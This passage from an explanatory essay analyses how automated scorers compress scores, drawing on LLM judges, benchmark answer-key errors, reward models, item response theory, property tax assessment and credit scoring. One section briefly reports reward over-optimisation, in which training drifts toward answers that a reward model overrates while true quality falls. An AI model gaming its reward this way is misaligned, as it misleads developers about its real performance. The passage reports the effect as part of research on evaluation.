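Even a very good judge will reject a right answer if the answer key is wrong. In 14 of the 100 disagreements the mathematicians examined, the problem or its reference answer was faulty. On one of these, GPT-5 gave a complete solution, while the reference listed only some of the valid cases. GPT-5 mini was instructed to treat the reference as correct, so it marked the better answer wrong. In another set of problems, GPT-5 said 28 times that it couldn't answer because the question referred to a missing image. Ballon and colleagues confirmed that the information was missing, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses incorrect.

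These errors lower the scores of capable systems the most. If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect system scores at most about 90%, while a system that solves only 20% of the problems loses about two points. The difference is even larger if only the best systems can solve the problems with wrong keys.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and a program rather than a language model checks the answers. A changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that in January 2026 the organisation found a fault in the grader for one of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier. Regrading showed that only GPT-5 Pro and versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it, so the fault had lowered only their scores, by about two points each.

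Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. But according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The share was about the same in the hardest tier as in the others. Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores jumped after the correction, but that the same models stayed in front. The old scores were therefore better evidence of which model was ahead than of how much any model could do.

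### How item response theory pulls abilities inward

Accuracy counts every question equally. Item response theory, a method from human testing, estimates a test-taker's ability from which questions it got right and how difficult they were. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a system with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply that chance rises with ability. The simpler Rasch model gives every question the same discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, counting safe responses as correct. It finds that discrimination varies about tenfold within each benchmark, so the Rasch model fits poorly.

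When strong systems all score near 100%, their accuracies differ very little. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) argues that ability estimates could delay this compression at the top, because they capture differences on hard questions better than accuracy does.

But the estimates often have a compression of their own. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* starts from a prior, an assumption about abilities before any answers are in. The prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is the most probable ability given both the prior and the answers. If every question has a discrimination of 1, this estimate satisfies

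number right − number expected at ability θ = θ.

A positive estimate therefore stops short of the ability that would fully explain the system's results. Consider a system with a true ability of 3, far above average, that gets exactly the expected number of questions right. Its estimated ability depends on the test:

| Number of questions | Average difficulty (b = 0) | Matched difficulty (b = 3) |
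|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

The pull toward the mean is strongest on short, easy tests. The system is expected to get 95% of the easy questions right, so each one provides little information about how far above average the system is. A question matched to the system's ability provides more than five times as much. On the short, easy test, a perfect score gives an estimate of only 2.1, whether the true ability is 3 or 6. Removing the prior wouldn't solve this, because a perfect score would then give an infinite estimate.

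The pull can also change the ranking of systems that take different tests. A system with a true ability of 2 that takes the long, easy test gets an estimate of about 1.9. That puts it ahead of the system with a true ability of 3 that takes the short test.

AI benchmarks have many questions but few systems, whereas exams for people often have thousands of test-takers. Estimates based on so few systems are unstable, which gives AI researchers a particular reason to use priors. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) therefore puts normal priors on both the systems' abilities and the questions. A single ability score can also miss a system's unusual strengths, so *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for how well each question suits each model.

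No one seems to have published how far the prior moves estimates for the top systems on real AI benchmarks, though it would be easy to measure by doubling the prior's width and seeing how much the estimates change. The table suggests that the effect is small on benchmarks with hundreds of suitably hard questions. It matters more for the short tests that item response theory makes possible. On a safety benchmark, the same pull would make the dangerous systems at the bottom look closer to average.

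### Why errors among the best answers matter most

Developers also use reward models, which are scorers trained on preferences, to train language models or to choose among their answers. Training raises the probability of answers with high rewards, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If r is an answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

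Uniform compression does little harm here. Halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so the developer can undo it by halving β. But ranking errors can do a lot of harm, depending on where in the ranking they occur. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Chasing the Tail* for a simple case in which true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the reward model misranks some answers.

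At β = 0.1, which means fairly strong training, correct rewards raise the average quality of the trained model's answers from 0.50 to 0.90. The average is still 0.90 if the reward model reverses the order of the worst half of the answers, but it is only 0.60 if the reward model reverses the order of the best half. The trained model rarely gives an answer from the bottom half, so the ranking of those answers has little effect on the average.

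Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve how the best answers were rewarded. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a second model scored answers by checking which criteria they met. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two answers, both from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or both from a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and added criteria that distinguished them. The researchers used each set of rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model and compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model.

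| Rubric | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health prompts | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and determined the win rates, so those two columns partly measure how well the trained model learned GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is better evidence because experts guided its rubrics, and the great pairs also beat the good pair there. The last two rows involved more refinement as well as better examples, so the cleanest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair.

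### Are the best answers really different?

A reward model can also give equally correct answers very different scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah won the men's doubles, so both answers are correct. One popular reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, −18.8, a higher score than Farah's.

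Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity. They measure how often a reward model ranks a better answer above a worse one, and separately how often it gives equally good answers about the same score. A reward model can be perfect on the first measure and poor on the second if the scores of equally good answers differ by random amounts, but always by less than the gap between one level of quality and the next. Such a model gets full marks on any benchmark where one answer is always better. But training will still favour some of the equally good answers over others, and the language model may learn whatever superficial feature the favoured answers share.

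Their remedy is to group the scores into steps. They run the reward model several times with random parts of its network switched off, measure how much each score varies, and treat answers with similar scores as ties. In tests on instruction-following and maths, training on the grouped scores was never significantly worse than training on the raw ones, and often much better.

This seems to contradict *Chasing the Tail*, which argues for finer distinctions among the best answers. But both papers criticize score differences that don't reflect quality, and they differ mainly on how many real differences remain at the top. That probably depends on the task. If a question asks for a name, two correct answers are equally good, but two long medical answers rarely are. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that quality comes in a limited number of levels, which suits questions with short factual answers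 better.

Identical top scores may therefore be correct rather than compressed. A developer can check by asking several people to compare the top answers without seeing the scores. If the people agree with one another more often than chance, the scorer is missing a difference between the answers. Language models are a poor substitute for people here because their judgements are about 200% more inconsistent when the answers are close in quality, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).

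### Why the winner is overrated

So far, the best answers have mostly scored too low. But the highest score is often too high, because luck probably helped raise it. Economists call this the winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating what the item is worth.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a prompt, and their true quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A scorer takes one reading of each, with errors whose standard deviation is also 10. On average, the best of the ten answers has a true quality of 65.4, but the answer with the highest reading has only 60.9, because it is often a different answer. Moving the readings some of the way toward 50 before reporting them changes the scores but not which answer wins.

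| Scorer | Score of the truly best answer (truth 65.4) | Score of the winner (truth 60.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| Reading moved a quarter of the way to 50 | 61.5 | 66.3 |
| Reading moved halfway to 50 | 57.7 | 60.9 |

The scorer in the middle row underrates the truly best answer by 3.8 points and overrates the winner by 5.4. Both can happen because the truly best answer is chosen by its true value and the winner by its score. The scorer in the last row is calibrated by score, so it doesn't overrate the winner, but it underrates the truly best answer the most.

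More candidates make the curse worse. With 1,000 answers instead of ten, the highest raw reading would average about 96, while that answer's true quality would average about 73. Calibration protects against this only while the answers resemble those used to calibrate. Training shifts the answers toward whatever the reward model overrates, so scores can keep rising while true quality falls, which Zhang and colleagues call reward over-optimisation.

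Picking the top scorer can also distort results on a leaderboard that underrates strong systems. Suppose ten systems are each truly right 95% of the time, and the judge from the start of this section marks each of them on its own 200 questions. The average score is 87%, but the highest of the ten scores is about 91% on average, which is still below 95%. Correcting that score for the judge's errors gives 101%, because the correction also magnifies the part of the score that came from luck. The developer can avoid this by testing the winner again on new questions and correcting only the new score. When choosing among answers instead of systems, the developer needs to have the winning answer judged again, preferably by a person or a different judge, because the same judge would probably repeat its mistake.

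## Who is harmed, and why unequally?

Who is harmed by compression depends on what a high score leads to. A high property assessment leads to a larger tax bill, so compression harms the owners of cheap homes. Berry found that the assessment ratios of these homes are about twice those of the most expensive homes. In most other uses, a high score leads to help, a reward or a restriction, and different people are harmed.

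| Use | What a high score brings | Who loses | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax | A larger bill | Owners of cheap homes | Owners of expensive homes |
| Medical screening | Earlier care | The most severely ill | Some mildly ill people, who get care sooner |
| Admissions and peer review | A place or a publication | The strongest applicants and papers | The weakest |
| Safety testing of AI | Restrictions or a delay | People whom the system could harm | Its developer, at least at first |

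If a government needs to raise a fixed amount from property tax, the overpayments equal the underpayments. Suppose a town needs $7,000 from the three homes in the earlier example, which are worth $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000. Accurate assessments would produce bills of $1,000, $2,000 and $4,000. With the assessor's values of $120,000, $200,000 and $340,000, the bills are $1,273, $2,121 and $3,606. The owner of the middle home overpays by $121, even though the assessor valued it correctly, because the owner of the most expensive home now pays a smaller share of the total.

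In medicine, seeing a healthy patient early doesn't make up for turning away a sick one. GPT-5 scored most of the worst clock drawings one level too high, so a clinic that ordered its waiting list by these scores could leave some of its most impaired patients waiting.

In admissions, compressing all scores toward the mean by the same proportion leaves the order of applicants unchanged, so the strongest applicants lose only when they must meet a fixed standard or when the size of a scholarship depends on the score.

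A student can ask for a regrade and a homeowner can appeal, but in safety testing, the people an AI system might harm usually don't see its score, so they can't object if its danger is underrated. The developer sees the score but has little reason to complain that the danger rating is too low.

### When the evidence says less about one group

Compression can also affect two groups differently even when their true scores have the same distribution. Suppose both groups have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the scorer makes the best possible prediction for each person. For one group the evidence explains 70% of the variance in true scores, and for the other only 40%, perhaps because its members have shorter records. The compression slope equals the share of variance explained, so the scorer pulls the second group's scores closer to the mean.

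| | Evidence explains 70% | Evidence explains 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the whole group | 50 | 50 |
| Average score of people truly at 80 | 71 | 62 |
| Chance that a person at 80 scores above 70 | 59% | 5% |
| Share of the group truly above 70 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Share of the group scoring above 70 | 0.84% | 0.08% |
| Average score of people truly at 20 | 29 | 38 |

The well-documented group has about eleven times as many members above the threshold, although the same number in each group deserve to be there. A developer who compared only the groups' average scores would find no difference.

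Selecting the highest scorers instead of setting a threshold wouldn't solve this, because someone in the well-documented group whose true score is 70 receives 64 on average, which is more than someone in the other group whose true score is 80 receives on average.

Sparse evidence helps some people. If the pass mark is 40, a person truly at 30 passes 19% of the time in the well-documented group and 66% of the time in the poorly documented group. A low pass mark therefore favours the poorly documented group as a whole, while a high one excludes its best members. If the score measures danger, the same effect makes the most dangerous members of the poorly documented group harder to detect, and other people are harmed.

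All of this assumes that the scorer adjusts for the quality of its evidence. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) analyses a selector that instead ranks people by their raw, noisy estimates. When such a selector accepts fewer than half the candidates, the group with noisier estimates is over-represented, because more of its members get a very high estimate by luck.

In the example, 10.3% of the poorly documented group would have raw readings above 70, compared with 4.7% of the well-documented group. But a person truly at 80 would pass only 79% of the time in the poorly documented group, compared with 94% in the well-documented group. The extra places go mostly to weaker members who had a lucky reading. A group can therefore have a higher acceptance rate even though its strongest members are less likely to be accepted than equally strong people in the other group.

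### Statistical discrimination

Economists reached this idea through the labour market. In 1972 Edmund Phelps described employers who can't observe a worker's skill and instead combine a test score with the average for the worker's group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out the model in full. If q is skill, ȳ is the group's average and y is the test score, the employer's best prediction is

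predicted skill = (1 − γ)ȳ + γy,

where γ is the test's reliability, the share of the variance in test scores that reflects real differences in skill.

Phelps's assumptions made the test more reliable for Black workers than for white workers. Aigner and Cain thought it more plausible that the test was less reliable for Black workers, because the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college admissions test, had predicted Black students' grades less reliably. In that case, if both groups had the same average skill, employers would pay high-scoring Black workers less than white workers with the same score, and low-scoring Black workers more. Black and white workers would earn the same on average, so Aigner and Cain did not count this as economic discrimination between the groups.

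Aigner and Cain adapt a model by the psychologist R. L. Thorndike in which employers hire only from the top of the range. Workers at the bottom whose skill an unreliable test overstates therefore gain nothing to offset the losses of those at the top whose skill it understates. In their extreme case, the test is perfect for white workers and useless for Black workers, and the hiring threshold is at average skill. Half the white workers get jobs and no Black workers do, although the two groups are equally skilled and the employer cares only about skill.

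Employers might also pay less to workers whose skill is uncertain. Aigner and Cain doubted that this could explain wage gaps of 10 to 30%. They argued that large firms can spread the risk, less cautious employers would bid up these workers' wages, and a gap that large would make it profitable to develop a better test. They concluded that statistical models probably don't explain most labour-market discrimination, and thought the threshold model was more relevant to college admissions. Automated scoring also commonly uses a fixed threshold, and a safety judge faces no market competition that would correct its mistakes.

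### Kelley's paradox

Groups can also fare differently when the evidence is equally good for both but their averages differ. Suppose one group's true ability averages 50 and another's averages 40, each with a standard deviation of 10, and half the variance in test scores within each group is noise. If one person from each group scores 70, the best predictions of their true abilities are 60 for the first and 55 for the second, because a score of 70 probably involved more luck in the second group.

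Suppose two people get the same score on a test, but the first belongs to a group with a higher average. If both took the test again, the first would do better on average. A gap would seem to have opened between them, though neither had changed. Psychometricians call this Kelley's paradox, after Truman Kelley, whose formula estimates a person's true score by pulling their test score toward their group's average.

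A college that treats equal test scores equally will thus underestimate people from the higher-scoring group relative to people from the lower-scoring one. But using Kelley's formula puts people from the lower-scoring group at a disadvantage compared with people of the same true ability in the other group. Among people whose true ability is 70, the predictions average 60 in the higher-scoring group and 55 in the lower-scoring one. With a cutoff of 60, half of these people in the higher-scoring group get in, compared with 16% in the lower-scoring group.

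### Is a score fair if it is calibrated for both groups?

The developer of such a scorer has a good defence. In both examples, the scores are calibrated within each group, so raising one group's scores would lead anyone who relied on them to overestimate its members on average.

Removing group membership from the data doesn't change this. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) proves that the best prediction remains calibrated within each group even if the scorer never sees anyone's group, provided the evidence accounts for the difference in the groups' averages. A lender who learned an applicant's group would then have no reason to change the cutoff.

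The reply is that calibration meets the lender's needs, but an applicant who would repay a loan wants the same chance of getting it as anyone else who would repay. Reich shows that this chance is generally lower in the group with the lower average, because the scorer pulls that group's scores toward a lower point. The gap grows with the difference between the averages and with the share of variance that the evidence leaves unexplained.

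Reich illustrates this with a US Census Bureau survey. A simple model used people's assets, debts and monthly income, but not their education, to predict whether they would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. Yet among people who did pay, those with no more than a high-school education were less likely to be classed as creditworthy than those with more. The payment data come from the survey, but the lender and its decisions are simulated.

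Leaving out sensitive data can make matters worse, because the scorer then has less information about everyone. Reich proves that creditworthy people in the lower-average group can match the other group's approval rate only if their group makes up a larger share of approvals than of creditworthy applicants, or if decisions about their group are more accurate than those about the other group.

Calibration within groups can also hide a difference that matters to the decision-maker. In the example with unequal evidence, 26% of the people who score 65 in the poorly documented group are truly above 70, compared with 18% in the other group.

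### Credit scores with less information

Credit scoring provides some of the best evidence that scorers have less information about some groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to data on their mortgages, incomes and backgrounds. They estimated whether rejected applicants would have defaulted by looking at how those applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans. The R² of a widely used credit score was 16 to 18% lower for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others.

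A gap of this size can matter a lot at a high threshold. If the evidence explained 58% of the variance in the invented example instead of 70%, the chance that a person whose true value is 80 clears the threshold of 70 would fall from 59% to 30%. This is only an illustration, since default is a yes-or-no outcome and lenders don't usually set their threshold so far above the average.

Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training, but the accuracy gap hardly shrank. About half of the gap came from differences in credit files, such as having few loans or a short history. These differences can persist because people whom lenders turn away have less chance to build a credit history.

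The effect on approvals is less certain than the gap in accuracy. Blattner and Nelson used their own model of mortgage lending to estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. No lender has tested this, and the estimate depends on assumptions such as normally distributed risk.

An experiment in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) found that people who evaluate candidates make similar errors. Evaluators knew how likely members of each group were to be above a bar, and could collect signals about each candidate before deciding. They misclassified above-the-bar candidates more often in the group with the worse odds, and below-the-bar candidates more often in the group with the better odds. This is direct evidence that error rates depended on both group and true level, though in an artificial task.

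The evaluators also rated the worse-odds group lower than the statistics justified. Candidates from that group were 6 percentage points less likely to be classed as above the bar when the pool also contained a better-odds group than when everyone had the same poor odds. The other group's odds carry no information about these candidates, so a scorer trying only to predict accurately would ignore those odds.

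### The racial gap in property assessment

The best real-world measurement of unequal harm comes from property tax. In *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-León and Howard (2022) used mortgage data to match US home sales from 2005 to 2016 to the sellers' race and ethnicity. They compared only homes under the same set of local governments, so the owners they compared faced the same intended tax rate. The average assessment ratio was 12.7% higher for Black owners than for white owners, and 9.8% higher for Black and Hispanic owners together. The median minority homeowner paid an extra $300 to $390 a year.

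Noise in sale prices is much less of a problem here than in studies of regressivity. A lucky sale moves a home into a higher price group but doesn't change the seller's race, so the noise averages out within each racial group. A systematic difference in prices could still distort the result. Avenancio-León and Howard checked for one using homes that sold more than once and found that Black sellers received about 2% more than white sellers in the same small area, which, if anything, makes the measured gap too small.

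Slightly more than half of the gap arises between neighbourhoods, and missing information seems to be the main reason. Assessments closely reflected how the market values a home's features, such as the number of bathrooms, but reflected the value of neighbourhood features much less closely. An assessor who applies one location value to half a city will overvalue homes in the less desirable neighbourhoods in that half. Because American cities are segregated, many of the overvalued homes belong to Black and Hispanic owners, even if the assessor doesn't know who owns them. The gap is largest in the most segregated counties.

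The regressive assessment of cheaper homes doesn't fully explain the racial gap. Among neighbourhoods with similar home values, assessment ratios were higher where more residents were Black. Controlling for the size, age and features of the homes left the gap almost unchanged. The gap was larger in places where people made more Google searches containing a racist slur, and the study can't rule out deliberate discrimination.

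Better neighbourhood data would probably narrow the gap. When Smith and colleagues added census data, excluding race, to their valuation models, average assessments fell in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black and tended to rise elsewhere. They had no information on individual owners, so the savings might have gone to non-Black residents of those neighbourhoods. Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *Assessment Caps and the Racial Assessment Gap*, found smaller racial gaps in places that cap annual increases in assessments, perhaps partly because a cap overrides the assessor's faulty valuation.

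These studies measure who pays too much, but they don't measure the unequal shrinkage in the invented example. Measuring that would require comparing how steeply assessments rise with true value within each racial group. The measured gap is a difference in average ratios, which could arise even if assessors knew equally little about everyone.

### Who appeals, and who wins

Within neighbourhoods of about 1,200 people, minority owners still had assessment ratios 5 to 6% higher than their neighbours. Avenancio-León and Howard looked for an explanation in appeals to the Cook County assessor from 2002 to 2015, comparing owners in the same small area and year.

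| | Average | Difference for Black owners |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who appeal in a year | 14.6% | 1.1 points lower |
| Appeals that succeed | 67.4% | 2.2 points lower |
| Reduction after a successful appeal | 12.0% | 0.48 points smaller |

Together, these differences widen the gap by about 0.2% a year. Avenancio-León and Howard calculate that this could add up to 2.8% over a typical 14-year stay, or about half of the gap within neighbourhoods. That estimate may be too high, because the yearly differences may not keep adding up. According to the county treasurer's office, a reduction normally lasts only until the next reassessment, which comes every three years. Still, when Avenancio-León and Howard followed the same homes over time, they found that assessments grew faster under Black or Hispanic owners than under white ones.

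Differences by income are much larger. *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (Cook County Treasurer's Office, 2025) reports that owners appealed about 46% of assessments in the county's richest areas and 11% in its poorest. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the 2021 reassessment had already lowered many valuations in poorer areas. But majority-Black and majority-Latino areas also had lower appeal rates than white areas with similar incomes.

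Property tax appeals from 2021 to 2023 raised bills by nearly 10% in the poorest areas and about 5% in the richest. Businesses won nearly 90% of the total reduction in assessed value, which shifted about $1.9 billion in tax onto homes of every price. Richer homeowners then offset more of their increase by appealing too.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) found the same mismatch in Philadelphia, where owners of cheaper homes were more likely to have grounds for an appeal but were under-represented among those who filed one. It also noted that a successful appeal can correct the city's records, which improves later assessments for the neighbours as well. Areas with few appeals therefore keep their bad data, and a model trained on those records will keep making the same mistakes.

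### Essays, patients and AI systems

Most of the unequal harm from automated judges is still inferred. The essay and triage results in earlier sections show how errors vary with the true level, averaged over all the writers or patients at that level. They don't show whether a strong essay by one kind of writer loses more points than an equally strong essay by another. For example, the newer judges scored English learners' essays far too low, but without native speakers' essays scored to the same standard, we can't tell whether the learners fared worse.

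Shrinkage may be unequal because a judge probably has less evidence when a patient describes symptoms briefly, or when an AI agent leaves a short record of what it did. But a prompted judge with little evidence doesn't necessarily move its scores toward the mean. It might treat a missing detail as a fault in an essay or as reassurance in a medical case, which would shift the whole group's scores instead of compressing them.

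A developer could test whether a judge compresses one group's scores more than another's by running the two-rater check separately for each group. Each group needs its own placebo slope, because human raters may also find one group harder to rate. The perfect judge in the earlier example had a slope of 0.67 against a single rating. In a group whose rating errors had three times the variance, its slope would be 0.40. Without separate placebo slopes, the judge would seem to compress that group's scores more, even though it compresses neither group's scores.

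The sample also needs enough extreme cases from every group, which is harder than finding enough overall. If 2% of cases are severe and a group makes up a tenth of the sample, 1,000 randomly chosen cases would include only about two severe ones from that group. For essays, Sunkavalli has released the raw results of all 110,571 scoring calls in the audit, so a researcher with information about the writers could start with those without paying for new scores.

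## Can compression be corrected, and at what cost?

The simplest way to correct the danger scores from the earlier example is to double each score's distance from 50. The compression slope rises from one-half to 1, so cases truly at 80 now score 80 on average instead of 65. If the alarm threshold stays at 70, the chance that such a case triggers the alarm rises from 16% to 84%. But the alarm now sounds for 7.9% of all cases, although only 2.3% have a true score above 70.

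The operator could have triggered the same alarms by lowering the threshold from 70 to 60, because a stretched score is above 70 exactly when the original score is above 60. Stretching the scores adds no information about which cases are dangerous.

Doubling restores the raw readings, so the scores are no longer calibrated by score. Cases that now score 80 have an average true danger of 65. No imperfect score can be unbiased in both senses, so rescaling can only replace one bias with the other.

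### Better information

Better evidence about each case reduces the compression and keeps the scores calibrated. Suppose the scorer gets four independent readings of each case instead of one, and again makes the best prediction from them. R² rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the average squared error falls from 50 to 20. Cases truly at 80 now score 74 on average.

| | One reading, alarm at 70 | One reading, alarm at 60 | Four readings, alarm at 70 | Four readings, alarm at 66 |
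|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases that trigger the alarm | 0.23% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Chance that a case at 80 triggers it | 16% | 84% | 84% | 98% |
| Share of cases truly above 70 that trigger it | 6% | 64% | 40% | 73% |
| Share of alarms where true danger is above 70 | 61% | 18% | 72% | 45% |

With four readings and an alarm at 66, the operator catches more of the dangerous cases than with one reading and an alarm at 60, and gets fewer than half as many alarms.

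The four readings have to make different mistakes, so running the same judge four times won't work. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated runs made essay scores more stable but not more accurate. The developer needs new evidence, such as the full record of what an AI agent did, or a second opinion from a person. Putting scored examples in the prompt is cheaper, but it helped GPT-5 much more with the best clock drawings than with the worst.

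### Changing how a model is trained

When better data isn't available, a developer can penalise compression during training. Acevedo Villena and colleagues designed two such penalties with the Cook County assessor's office. Let eᵢ be the log of home i's estimated value minus the log of its sale price, and cᵢ be the log of its sale price minus the average log sale price. Ordinary training minimises the average of eᵢ². If estimates are too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, eᵢ and cᵢ tend to have opposite signs, and the average of their product, C, is negative.

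The Direct penalty adds the square of C to the quantity that training minimises:

average of eᵢ² + (ρ/2) × C².

The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty. When C is negative, the penalty pushes estimates down for homes that sold below the typical price and up for homes that sold above it.

The Surrogate penalty gives more weight to errors on unusually cheap and unusually expensive homes:

average of (1 + ρcᵢ²) × eᵢ².

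With ρ = 1, a home at the typical price has a weight of 1, and one at five times or one-fifth of that price has a weight of 3.6. The added term is never smaller than ρC², which is why the researchers call it a surrogate. It is also stricter than ρC², because the errors from overvaluing one cheap home and undervaluing another can cancel out in C but not in the surrogate.

The researchers trained LightGBM, the assessor's type of model, with each penalty, and chose the strengths using sales from before the test period. They also tried stretching the original model's log estimates away from their average by 2.7%, without any retraining. These are the results on the held-out sales from late 2023 and 2024:

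| Model | PRB | VEI | R² for prices | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.088 | −26.2% | 0.893 | $75,976 |
| Direct | −0.066 | −18.6% | 0.901 | $74,167 |
| 2.7% stretch | −0.066 | −19.1% | 0.900 | $74,151 |
| Surrogate | −0.045 | −12.6% | 0.897 | $75,468 |
| Surrogate and 2.7% stretch | −0.024 | −5.4% | 0.901 | $74,411 |

The Surrogate cut the price-related bias (PRB) by about half and brought it within the adopted range. On sales from 2025, it cut the PRB by 39%, from −0.103 to −0.062.

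The correction raised R² slightly, but it also raised the Surrogate's typical error on the log scale, where a 10% error counts the same for a cheap home as for an expensive one. That error rose by 3.1% on the held-out sales and 1.7% on the 2025 sales. The gains in R² partly reflect a change in the overall level of the estimates, and they shrink or reverse once the researchers adjust for that change.

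Direct had almost exactly the same effect as the 2.7% stretch. Acevedo Villena and colleagues prove that the two are identical in a linear model, because the penalty only spreads the estimates out around their average. Tree-based models can respond in more complicated ways, but this one barely did at moderate penalty strengths. The Surrogate, however, changed the shape of the errors in a way that rescaling can't.

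Stronger penalties had larger drawbacks. At the highest strength tested, Direct brought the VEI to 0.7%, but the average error rose to $84,918 and the assessment ratios became more spread out. At the same strength, Surrogate overcorrected, with a PRB of +0.042, so expensive homes had higher ratios than cheaper ones.

The researchers also tried the penalties in eight other counties, setting their strengths to cut the log slope by a quarter on earlier sales. On 2025 sales, both penalties reduced the PRB in every county, by a median of 62% for Direct and 64% for the Surrogate, compared with 53% for stretching. Errors on the log scale rose in every county, typically by 1 to 3%, but by 11% for the Surrogate in one county.

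The assessor's public software now includes Direct as an option. But all of these results come from a research version of the system, so they don't show what the penalty would do to official assessments.

Both penalties treat the sale price as the home's true value, so they also penalize the apparent regressivity that comes from noise in prices. In the earlier example, the perfect judge has a slope of 0.67 against a single noisy rating. Raising that slope to 1 would widen the spread of its correct scores by half, so a case with a true score of 80 would get 95. A partial correction is therefore safer than a full one unless the developer knows how noisy the reference scores are.

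### Separate models for cheap and expensive homes

Candogan, Han and Lu (2023), in *Achieving Fairness and Accuracy in Regressive Property Taxation*, took a different approach to Cook County's model. They divided homes into three or five segments by the previous year's assessed value and trained a separate model on each. Two similar homes on either side of a boundary could then get very different values, so the researchers blended the models, giving most weight to the one for the home's own segment.

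With five segments, the best version raised R² on test sales from 0.829 to 0.865. It also cut the researchers' main measure of regressivity by about 85%. That measure adds up how far the ratios of cheaper homes exceed those of more expensive ones.

These figures are probably too favourable, because Candogan and colleagues chose the segment boundaries and blending settings that gave the best R² on the same test sales. The method also depends on the old assessments. If last year's model badly overvalued a cheap home, the home can be assigned to a segment that is too expensive, and that segment's model will pull its estimated value toward an average that is too high.

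### What it costs to remove compression entirely

For a scorer that starts out calibrated, there is a simple formula for the cost. Its compression slope is R², so the developer has to divide each score's distance from the mean by R² to bring the slope to 1. If V is the variance of the true values, the average squared error rises from V(1 − R²) to

V(1 − R²) ÷ R².

Full correction divides the average squared error by R². In the danger example, R² is one-half, so the error doubles from 50 to 100.

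Building the correction into training doesn't avoid this cost. In their 2026 paper, Lee and Chen fit a linear regression under the condition that its slope on the true value must equal 1. In Lee and Chen's 2024 paper, they predict people's ages from brain scans. Ordinary models guess too old for young people and too young for old people. The researchers therefore required the average prediction to be right among people below the average age, and also among those above it. The formula predicts the results of both methods closely:

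| Test | Slope before | Squared error before | Error predicted by the formula | Actual error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, informative predictors | 0.84 | 0.246 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| Simulation, weak predictors | 0.34 | 0.994 | 2.97 | 3.01 |
| Brain age, UK Biobank | 0.33 | 37.6 | 114 | 117 |

Correcting compression adds little error when the predictors are good and a great deal when they are poor. If R² is below one-half, the fully corrected scores have a larger average squared error than giving every case the average score.

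Correcting the brain-age model, for example, raised its typical error from 6.1 to 10.8 years. Judging from the original model's error and slope, guessing the average age for everyone would be off by only about 7.5 years. But the correction did reduce the bias it targeted. Before it, the model overestimated the age of the youngest quarter by 7.3 years and underestimated that of the oldest quarter by 6.3. Afterwards, it overestimated the youngest by 1.5 years and the oldest by 0.1. Age is known exactly, so noise in the reference can't explain these results.

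Lee and Chen's 2026 paper explains when the extra error is worth accepting. Researchers often use predicted values to study something else, and compression shrinks every relationship they find. If one AI system's transcripts are on average six points more dangerous than another's, a slope of one-half reduces the gap in scores to three points. Doubling each score's distance from the mean restores the full gap, and the added noise averages out over thousands of transcripts. This works only if the scorer makes the same kinds of errors on both systems.

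### Matching a judge's scores to human scores

A developer who uses a prompted judge usually can't retrain it, but can adjust its scores to match a sample of human ones. Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. Each correction used 100 human-scored essays, and Sunkavalli measured the typical error on 400 others. The slopes in the table are rough estimates from the judges' average spread and correlation with the human scores.

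| Correction | Typical error | Estimated slope against human scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 0.40 |
| Shift by the average offset | 160 | 0.40 |
| Linear equating | 154 | 0.27 |
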